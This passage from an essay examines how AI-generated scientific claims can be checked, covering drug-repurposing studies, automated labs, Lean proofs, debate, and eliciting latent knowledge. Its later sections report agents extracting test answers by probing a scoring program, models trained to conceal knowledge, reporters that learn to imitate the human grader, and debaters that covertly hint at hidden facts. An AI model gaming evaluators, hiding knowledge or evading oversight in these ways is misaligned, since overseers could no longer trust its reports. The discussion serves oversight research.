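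Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If exactly two of the five work, random choice would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. People also helped with Co-Scientist's choices. They asked for drugs that act on epigenetic modifiers, proteins that control which genes are active. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* also states that experts selected three of the top-ranked hypotheses to pursue.

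*AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025) first reported on 14 drugs. The journal version, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, covers 25, of which five worked: two from Co-Scientist's group of three, and three that researchers already knew to reduce fibrosis. Setting aside those three known drugs, a random pick of three from the remaining 22 would include both successes only about 1% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that Co-Scientist chose well, provided the other 19 drugs were serious candidates. If the researchers included some of them for another purpose, such as measuring toxicity, the comparison overstates the evidence for Co-Scientist.

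One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer. One effect of a scarring signal is to change how cells package their DNA, and vorinostat reduced that change by 91% in the organoids. This doesn't show that it would help a patient, whose liver has a blood supply, an immune system and often years of damage. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) draws the same distinction for Co-Scientist's proposals against acute myeloid leukaemia, which researchers also tested in cells. Such results support the claim that the system, with expert guidance, produced candidates that worked in the laboratory.

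### Robin and a drug for blindness

Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, analyses the results of its experiments and uses them to propose new ones. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Nature* later published descriptions of both systems, according to Stuff, but the details here come from the 2025 preprint.

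Robin read 151 papers and suggested ten disease mechanisms. It then chose one, the declining ability of cells behind the retina to swallow and digest debris, and proposed 30 drugs that might restore that ability. A language model ranked the drugs, and the researchers tested the top five. One of these, Y-27632, increased the cells' uptake, so Robin analysed the results and proposed more drugs. The researchers tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use against glaucoma.

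The researchers did not test any drugs that people had proposed without Robin. They found that, on average, about seven of the ranking model's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. But they had based the model's instructions on expert choices, so this agreement shows that the model imitates the experts, but not whether the experts can tell which drugs will work.

With 15 tests at a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 54%. The main result is still unlikely to be due to chance, because Y-27632 and ripasudil block the same enzyme, and an earlier paper had already found that Y-27632 improves uptake in such cells. These two facts also made ripasudil's success a much safer prediction than an unrelated drug's.

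The size of the effect is less certain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analysis subtracted a background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues say this signal was minimal, so it doesn't explain the gap. The experiment also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, and they acknowledge that a definitive comparison of the two drugs would require testing more doses.

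Robin recommended feeding the cells fragments of the retina's light-sensing cells, the debris they normally clear. The researchers instead used fluorescent particles made from *E. coli*, because these were available. The result therefore shows that ripasudil helps a laboratory cell line swallow bacterial particles. The preprint describes the drug as "a novel treatment" for the disease, but whether it preserves anyone's sight is unknown.

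### Kosmos and discoveries from existing data

Kosmos takes a research question and a dataset, then reads papers and analyses the data for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports, either against the literature or by their own analysis. The experts could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had used to support each statement.

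| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |
| All 102 statements | 79.4% |

The percentages imply that experts checked only 19 interpretations and found 11 accurate, so the true accuracy rate could easily be 40% or 75%. Interpretations matter most to anyone looking for a new hypothesis, because a correct calculation can still lead to a wrong explanation. Mitchener and colleagues attribute many of the errors to Kosmos treating statistically significant results as scientifically important.

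The Kosmos paper also highlights seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings that Kosmos had not seen. In one of these three, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and reached the same conclusion as the scientists who had collected them. Its estimates for the 15 main substances were almost identical to theirs. This agreement is evidence that Kosmos can analyse data as a specialist would, but it adds little evidence for the proposed mechanism because both analyses used the same mice.

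In one of the new discoveries, Kosmos found that a family of flippase genes becomes less active with age in nerve cells of a brain region that Alzheimer's disease damages early. Flippases are proteins that keep a certain fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. When this fat reaches the outer side, it signals immune cells to eat the cell. Kosmos proposed that the loss of flippases makes these nerve cells vulnerable.

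Mitchener and colleagues found the same trend in data from people with Alzheimer's disease and, more weakly, in a second set of mouse data, so the trend is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. These findings are much weaker evidence that losing flippases causes the damage, because sick cells may reduce the activity of many genes. An experimenter could test whether the loss is the cause by restoring flippase activity in old mice and counting the surviving cells.

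Mitchener and colleagues describe checks on the seven discoveries, but none was a new experiment designed to test Kosmos's explanation. The scientists supplied the questions and the data, and the paper doesn't compare Kosmos with a control group of human researchers given the same task. The seven highlighted discoveries also can't show how many of Kosmos's other findings were wrong.

### When the instrument confirms a wrong claim

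Physical experiments can also mislead if the measurement cannot distinguish the claimed result from a similar one. One example is A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that computer models have predicted, and a program identifies each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

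In 2024 Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

In the predicted crystals, each element has its own positions. In many real crystals, two metals share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce nearly the same strong peaks in an X-ray pattern and differ only in some weak ones. A program that mostly matches the strong peaks will therefore report success for either version. Suppose it reports the ordered compound in 90% of the samples that contain it and in 80% of those that contain the disordered version. The report would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, and repeating the measurement would hardly help because the program makes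 the same mistake each time.

Ceder's team accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully but maintained that A-Lab had made the compounds. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to illustrate how "success" depends on trustworthy measurement. A suitable control would fit both the ordered structure and the known disordered one to each pattern, and count a success only if the ordered one fitted clearly better. Running the program on samples of known disordered compounds would also show how often it misidentifies them as new.

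### The case for adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (April 2026) that AI agents make this kind of self-deception easier. When an agent writes software, it can run the program and see whether it works, so each attempt eliminates wrong versions. But when it analyses a fixed dataset, it can keep changing the statistical method until something looks significant, and nothing in the data forces it to give up a false explanation. They conclude that scientists should treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

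Fa and Culjak demonstrated the problem with data from a US health survey. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and another to find no such relationship. Both agents had to use defensible methods, but they could choose which people to include and which other factors to adjust for.

| Agent's instruction | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
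|---|---|---|---|
| Find a relationship | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find none | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

Each agent reached the conclusion it had been asked for, but their numbers conflict less than their conclusions do. The first agent's estimate of −0.045 lies inside the second agent's interval, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the small effect that the first one found. That effect is also tiny on a scale from 0 to 27. A reader who saw only one report, with the words "significant" or "no association", would miss all of this.

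Fa and Culjak propose that researchers who use agents publish each claim with their best attempt to refute it. Because agents make it very easy to produce an analysis, they also make it very easy to look for other explanations, and reviewers could run their own agents to try to refute the result. This would have exposed the vitamin D problem, since a second agent could have shown how much the answer depends on the choice of method.

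A critic that only reanalyses the data is limited by the same data as the original agent. If the survey didn't record how much time people spent outdoors, no analysis could fully separate the effect of vitamin D from the effects of exercise or sunlight. A critic built on the same language model may also share the first agent's mistakes. Fa and Culjak therefore consider POPPER a useful start, but want agents to design physical experiments where rival explanations predict different results.

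Such an experiment can be simple. If vitamin D itself reduces depression, giving people supplements should improve their depression scores compared with a placebo. If the correlation exists only because people with more vitamin D spend more time outdoors, the supplements should make no difference. Another survey that found the same correlation would not distinguish between these explanations, because both predict it.

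### The testing bottleneck

Making hypotheses easier to generate does not reduce the resources needed to test each one by experiment. According to Google DeepMind, many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities where they run their experiments, and the shortage will get worse as AI agents produce more hypotheses.

The company recommends opening existing laboratories to more researchers and building automated ones. It concedes that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and that robots can't make cells grow faster. A-Lab's experience suggests that a faster laboratory also produces false confirmations faster if nobody has checked its measurements.

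Better records would at least let outsiders check claims without repeating all the work. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems that automate research, mostly in computing, and found that 83% had publicly available code but only 38% had publicly available random seeds or execution logs, which are needed to reproduce a run. Nine of the systems were supposed to generate, test and revise ideas without human help. Only one of the nine had outside validation of its tests, and it was built before language-model agents existed.

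A laboratory that can test only a few ideas relies heavily on the person or system that ranks them. If it chose 100 hypotheses at random from the 10,000, it would test about one true hypothesis and probably couldn't distinguish it from the five false positives. If a ranking raised the share of true hypotheses among those 100 from 1% to 10%, the same number of experiments would yield about eight true positives and four or five false ones.

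To tell how good an AI system's ranking is, researchers have to test some of its lower-ranked ideas and some human ones alongside its top-ranked ones. If 30% of the system's ideas work and 10% of the scientists' do, researchers need to test about 60 ideas from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The liver study tested three ideas from the system and two from scientists.

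## Breaking a claim into steps that can be checked

People can check some claims without a laboratory by dividing them into steps small enough to check one at a time. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), written versions of the proof that Levent Alpöge and Claude had found ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released it only as computer code. The code is about 17 million lines long, and within a day computers had checked every step.

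### How a computer checks a proof

The code uses Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, is one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A textbook might prove in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even, but a formal proof spells out more:

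1. a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n (definition of "even").
2. a + b = 2m + 2n (substitution).
3. 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) (a rule of arithmetic).
4. a + b is even (definition of "even").

A program can check that each line of a proof follows by the rule cited for it without understanding why the proof works. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. Every proof has to pass the kernel (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*), and the check is the same whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof.

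Checking every step matters because a single wrong one can ruin a proof. If a proof had a million steps and one was wrong, a reader who checked 1,000 at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one program checked the full proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in just over three minutes on 64.

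Until recently, the obstacle was writing the formal proof. Hales estimates that people spent 20 work-years writing one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI generated a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### What people still had to check

The kernel confirms that the code proves a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in his Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a short Lean version that looks right but also allows zero, so it is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³) and nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because an AI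 system could then prove the wrong statement.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this check was fairly easy. The formal statement is that every point s where the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on. A number theorist can compare this with the conjecture in any textbook. The definition of the zeta function comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

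Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. A Lean file may also prove less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

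People also have to check the axioms, the statements a proof takes for granted. Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom, so a dishonest author could declare the conjecture as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms, which allow mathematicians to choose an element from any non-empty collection, to treat logically equivalent statements as equal, and to treat equivalent objects as one.

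Finally, the checker itself might be faulty. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, Lean's kernel and an outdated version of an independent checker both accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The two checkers had unrelated bugs, which developers have since fixed.

Lean's developers responded with checkers that have themselves been mathematically verified. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, which has been proved never to accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Its compiler could still contain a bug, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language.

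The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that both versions accepted Alpöge's proof, as did Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists what could still go wrong after the strictest checks: the logic could be unsound, the comparison tool or its protected environment could fail, all the checkers could share a bug, or people could have misread the statement. Each of these is very unlikely for the Riemann proof, so the checks on it have a far lower false pass rate than any check on a decipherment.

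The check covers only the formal proof, though. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that certain equations of fluid flow can break down, which the company published in both prose and Lean. They show that the two arguments don't match. The theorem is still proved, but the Lean check isn't evidence that the written argument is sound.

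### Questions that a prover cannot foresee

Few claims outside mathematics have a formal proof. Computer scientists also use interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind person that two balls, which look identical to her, are red and green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend has to say whether she swapped them. The friend can always answer correctly if the colours differ but can only guess if they don't, so a false claim passes one round half the time and 20 rounds about one time in a million. After 20 correct answers, she has good evidence that the colours differ, even though she still can't see them.

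The method depends on a check that a false claim is likely to fail. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the organiser checks one of its J requirements at random, a bad schedule has at least a 1/J chance of failing. This guarantee is weak, because the organiser would have to check 190 of 200 requirements to have a 95% chance of finding a single conflict.

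A better question makes one error show up in many places. Multiplying two large tables of numbers, called matrices, takes a lot of work, and a wrong answer may differ from the right one in a single entry. Freivalds' check, which Zhang and colleagues also discuss, tests a claimed product C = A × B as follows:

1. Choose a random column r of zeros and ones.
2. Calculate B × r, and multiply A by the result.
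3. Calculate C × r, and compare the two answers.

If only one entry of C is wrong, the answers differ whenever r has a one in the matching position, which happens half the time. If several entries are wrong, their errors can cancel out, but switching one of the matching numbers in r between zero and one would then make the answers differ. A wrong product therefore passes a round at most half the time. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for standard matrix multiplication.

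Zhang and colleagues turn such checks into a procedure for people to follow. A person accepts the AI's claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if one fails or time runs out. An eloquent explanation doesn't count as evidence unless it leads to a check with a known false pass rate. More checks are not always better, because people make mistakes. If a false claim passes each check half the time and a person wrongly fails a true one on 2% of checks, seven checks let through 0.8% of false claims and 87% of true ones. Twenty checks let through almost no false claims, but only 67% of true ones.

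Zhang and colleagues also had one language model question another about difficult exam problems. The answers that the questioning model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Unlike checking a random entry in a schedule, a language model's challenge to an exam answer has no guaranteed chance of exposing a mistake.

### Claims that depend on many judgements

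A claim may depend on something that no verifier can calculate, such as a person's judgement of whether a document shows a crime. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) explain that no efficient method can verify every computation of this kind. They therefore consider only robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong.

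Suppose an AI system reaches a verdict from 1,000 judgements, and the verdict can be false only if more than 100 of them are wrong. If the verdict is false, a person who checks 29 judgements at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong one. If a single wrong judgement could change the verdict, the person would have to check 950 for the same chance.

A dishonest AI system could adapt its answers to the questions it has already received. Guan and colleagues prevent this by saving the model's state and restoring it before each question, so no answer can depend on another question. The protection fails if the model can store notes somewhere the restoration doesn't reach. In their experiment, an image classifier replaced the human judge. The verifier consulted it a median of about 76 times, while running the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million consultations.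 The verifier still needs a correct answer to each question it samples.

### How debate narrows a dispute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second AI system could find the decisive step for the judge. Suppose one AI claims that a million payments in a company's records add up to $500 million, and another says they don't. The debate then goes like this:

1. The first AI states a total for each half of the list.
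2. The judge confirms that the two totals add up to $500 million.
3. If the overall total is wrong, at least one half's total must be wrong too. The second AI picks a half to dispute.
4. They repeat this with the disputed half until only one payment is left.
5. The judge looks up that payment. If the first AI stated it correctly, the first AI wins.

The judge does 20 small sums and looks up one payment. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in theory, a judge who can do only quick calculations could use this method to settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the full computation would take too long to run.

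That result assumes that one debater argues for the truth and can find the flaw in a false argument. As Guan and colleagues point out, overseers need help most when they don't know whether they can trust any AI. A dishonest debater might also present an argument too tangled for an honest one to find the flaw. If both debaters share a mistake, as language models often do, neither will dispute it.

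### The debate experiments

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about long passages of text. Only the debaters could read the passage. Each judge chose between two answers after the debaters argued for them. The debaters could quote from the passage, and a program marked the genuine quotations.

| Judges | Accuracy without a debate | Accuracy with a debate | Likelihood ratio of a verdict after a debate |
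|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 76% | about 3 |
| People | 60% | 88% | about 7 |

The last column assumes that judges make mistakes equally often whichever answer is right. A likelihood ratio of 7 is useful when two answers start out equally likely, but it would raise a claim's probability from 1% to only about 7%.

Researchers also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or person argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, where people played all the roles, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

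In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images, using weaker language models to judge stronger ones. Judges again did better with debate than with consultancy. Debate was also clearly better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results of that comparison were mixed on the other tasks. Both 2024 studies used models that are now far out of date, so the exact accuracies are weak evidence about current systems.

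The text-based tasks are also unusually favourable to debate. When a dispute is about what the passage says, a debater can quote it and a program can confirm the quotation. Debaters have no such passage to quote when the dispute is about an undeciphered script.

### Facts that an argument cannot supply

Most theories of debate assume that an AI system has an advantage over its judge because it can calculate more. Lechner and colleagues argue that the advantage more likely comes from facts the AI has learned about the world. Even a very advanced computer probably can't solve the hardest versions of certain problems quickly. They suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, works because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature, not because it can solve the hardest cases.

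If they are right, debate will help less in practice than in theory. A judge can check the intermediate results of a calculation, as with the company's payments, but a pattern learned from thousands of examples may have no such results to check. For example, logic alone can't show that a model has correctly recognised which elephant a rumble addresses, so the judge has to examine recordings or test the model's predictions.

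Judges also make mistakes, and a model that learns from their verdicts can multiply them. For any fixed number d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that can be learned with at most d mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge errs k times, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d × k. With a d of 20, each wrong verdict could therefore lead to many mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes can stay close to the number of wrong labels in the long run. These are worst-case results, so they don't show what usually happens.

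A debate can lead the judge to a correct verdict and also to false or irrelevant beliefs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater often has several honest ways to win and can pick the one that also influences the judge on another matter. For example, a debater who has to show that a fish sign is common on Indus seals could mention only seals that suit a Tamil reading. The judge would correctly conclude that the sign is common, but might also conclude that the seals' language was Tamil.

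Holland and colleagues study a debate in which one AI reports a series of probabilities and a rival can challenge any that are too inaccurate. If the rule tolerates an error of 0.01 and the true probability is 0.5, the AI can report 0.505 or 0.495 to hint at a hidden fact without losing the debate. Each hint reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking groups of consecutive rounds for errors that lean the same way. This makes it riskier for the AI to keep hinting in the same direction, but gives the judge more work.

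### A dispute over one sign

Suppose an Indus seal shows six strokes followed by a fish. One AI reads it as Old Tamil *aru-mīn*, "six stars", a name for the Pleiades. This follows Parpola's proposal that the fish can stand for a star. A second AI disputes the reading, and a judge asks both AIs to go through it step by step.

| Step in the argument | How the judge can check it |
|---|---|
| The seal shows six strokes and a fish | Look at the seal |
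| The strokes come first | Study how carvers squeezed signs in at the end of a line |
| *Mīn* means both "fish" and "star" in Old Tamil | Use a dictionary |
| Old Tamil texts use "six stars" for the Pleiades | Read the texts |
| The fish on this seal stands for "star" | No known way |

The second AI accepts the first four steps but maintains that the fish sign simply means a fish, perhaps as part of a record of six fish. The debate has succeeded in narrowing the judge's task to settling the value of one sign, but nobody alive knows that value.

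The first AI could argue that "star" also makes sense on other seals. But a wrong value can pass that consistency check, and the second AI could dispute what the fish means on each of those seals too. More rounds would produce more disputes of the same kind. If the judge has to name a winner, the verdict will depend on who argues better or on what the judge already believed, so its likelihood ratio could be close to 1.

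Checking the other steps can't make up for the missing one, because a claim is never more probable than its least certain step. Suppose the five steps are independent, and the first four each have a 90% chance of being true while the last has a 10% chance. The reading then has a 6.6% chance of being true, and confirming the first four steps with certainty would raise this only to 10%. But an observer who saw the judge approve four of the five steps might easily think the reading was nearly proven.

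Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the judge would reject the reading, because no check with a known false pass rate covers the last step. Rejecting it is right for someone who needs proof, but doesn't show that the reading is false. The debate could still refute a bad reading. For example, if the first AI had relied on a nonexistent Tamil word, the judge could have discovered this in a dictionary.

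### Where the steps end

Whether a claim can be settled this way depends on its last disputed step, and on whether anyone can answer it.

| Claim | Last step in dispute | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a formal proof | Whether one line follows from others | The kernel |
| The total of a million payments | The amount of one payment | The company's records |
| What a long document says | The wording of one sentence | The document |
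| A drug slows scarring by blocking an enzyme | Whether it blocks the enzyme, and whether scarring slows | Laboratory tests and a trial |
| A reading of an Indus seal | The value of one sign | Nothing currently known |
| An English translation of a whale coda | What the coda means | Nothing currently known |

For the theorem, the payments and the document, dividing the claim replaces a judgement that is too hard for people with one that they or a computer can make. Dividing the drug claim is also useful, though argument can only identify which experiment to run. Dividing the seal reading or the whale translation still leaves one part that can't be checked against ground truth.

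Evaluators can still separate out the parts of such a claim that can be checked. In a debate over how to translate a whale coda, one AI might predict that the coda makes nearby whales dive, and the other that it doesn't. Researchers could settle that by playing the coda to whales, even if the debaters never agreed on a translation.

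## When an AI is trained or selected to pass the check

Playing a coda to whales is a fair test of a prediction that someone wrote down beforehand, but a much weaker one if an AI system proposes 1,000 predictions and its developers report only one that came true. Researchers usually measure a check's false pass rate on honest attempts, so that rate no longer applies once people or training select outputs for passing.

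### How selection weakens a check

Suppose a check has a false pass rate of 1%, and an AI system produces 1,000 wrong candidates whose errors are independent. On average ten of them pass, and the chance that none passes is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. In general, with a false pass rate f and n wrong candidates:

chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Wrong candidates tried | Chance that at least one passes | False pass rate needed to keep that chance at 1% |
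|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.001% |

A reader who sees only the winning candidate learns almost nothing from its pass. At least one of the 1,000 candidates would have passed whether or not any of them was right, so the pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

When a researcher selects among candidates, others can correct for the selection if they know how many the researcher tried. They can also repeat the whole search on a control, as Zenil and Uthamacumaran did with the Arecibo message.

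An agent that retries is harder to correct for because it can use each score to improve its next attempt. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents a research problem and let them submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, used the copy with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

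Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring program by changing one yes-or-no prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. With exact scores, this method could reveal every answer to a 500-question test in about 500 submissions. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks.

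Training a model on a check's score changes the outputs it produces. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are right, and a check passes every right output and 1% of the wrong ones. About 92% of the passing outputs are then right. If developers reward passing until the model produces only outputs that pass, and the mix of passing outputs stays the same, the model will be right about 92% of the time. The model has improved, but all its remaining errors now pass, so running the check again doesn't help distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.

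The same training works badly on a very hard task. If one output in 10,000 is right before training, the trained model will pass the check every time but be right only about 1% of the time. It may be right even less often, since training favours whichever passing outputs are easiest to produce. A whale translator rewarded for its score on the shuffle test could learn to preserve only the order of the segments.

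### Eliciting latent knowledge

An AI system may have information that would expose a wrong answer, even if nobody checking the answer has it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how developers could train a system to report such information. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

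A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake could produce a video that shows nothing wrong. To predict that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the swap in its calculations. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

At least two very different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out, while the human simulator reports what a person who watched the video would believe.

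| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber visibly takes it | "No" | "No" | "No" |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | "No" | "Yes" | No reliable label |

The translator reports what the AI believes, while the simulator reports what people would conclude. Both give the same answers on cases that people judge correctly, so adding more of these cases doesn't help distinguish them. But if people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training cases in a predictable way, the simulator can match every label while the translator matches only 99%, so training will favour the simulator.

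Christiano and colleagues propose remedies and then look for a conceivable situation in which each would fail.

| Remedy | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person who did the tampering labels the case | The labels cover tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter simulates a more careful observer, who still misses tricks that no person understands |
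| AI assistants teach people what the predictor has learned | People can then label harder cases | The teaching may take far more computation than training the predictor did |
| Prefer a simpler reporter | Simulating a person requires a model of human reasoning | Translating from a very large predictor may be even more complicated |
| Prefer a faster reporter | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the training cases |
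| Prefer a reporter that reads the early steps of the prediction | The predictor calculates the video last | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what happens |
| Penalise answers that conflict across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | The reporter can learn to give answers that look consistent |

The failure in the fifth row could arise when a robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the tampering succeeds, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, though the robber has not yet taken it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could answer "Yes" at that point.

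Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat a consistency check, because otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth. They still thought a well-chosen check might make honest answers the easiest to compute. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, and Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

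The problem was still open in June 2026, when Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved two theorems about it in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They define an honest answer as the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. The first theorem applies when the people or programs that grade the answers make mistakes that a system can learn to predict. Every system that maximises its score in all circumstances will then simulate the grader. The second theorem applies when graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that uses only the system's behaviour may then still produce a system that simulates the grader.

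The second theorem is only about what may happen, so it doesn't show that simulators are likely. Real training doesn't select at random among systems with equal scores, and it might happen to favour honest ones. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal calculations. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which removes one of the hardest parts of the original problem.

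Experiments have had some success at extracting knowledge that researchers planted in a model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for instance, wrote its replies as if it knew the user was a woman but denied this when asked. Writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue was the most effective way to extract the secret, ahead of tools that read the model's activations. But people have a word for a user's sex, and the researchers already knew the secret, so they could tell when they had found it.

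*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes instead that developers tell the model during training how good the evaluation of each answer is, and later ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could take "ideal" to mean a slightly more careful person. On every case people can judge, its answers would look the same as if it had understood the word correctly.

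### Trusting a model beyond its labels

Developers often have correct labels for easy questions but not for the hard ones they care about. In easy-to-hard generalisation, they train a model on the easy questions and rely on it for the hard ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, they train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers hold back the correct labels and use them to measure:

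performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. The student has then recovered 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%. A student that copied all the teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

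Collin Burns and other researchers at OpenAI introduced this measure in 2023. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. It did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

Wen and colleagues gave that last task to their nine agents, using much smaller models as teacher and student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

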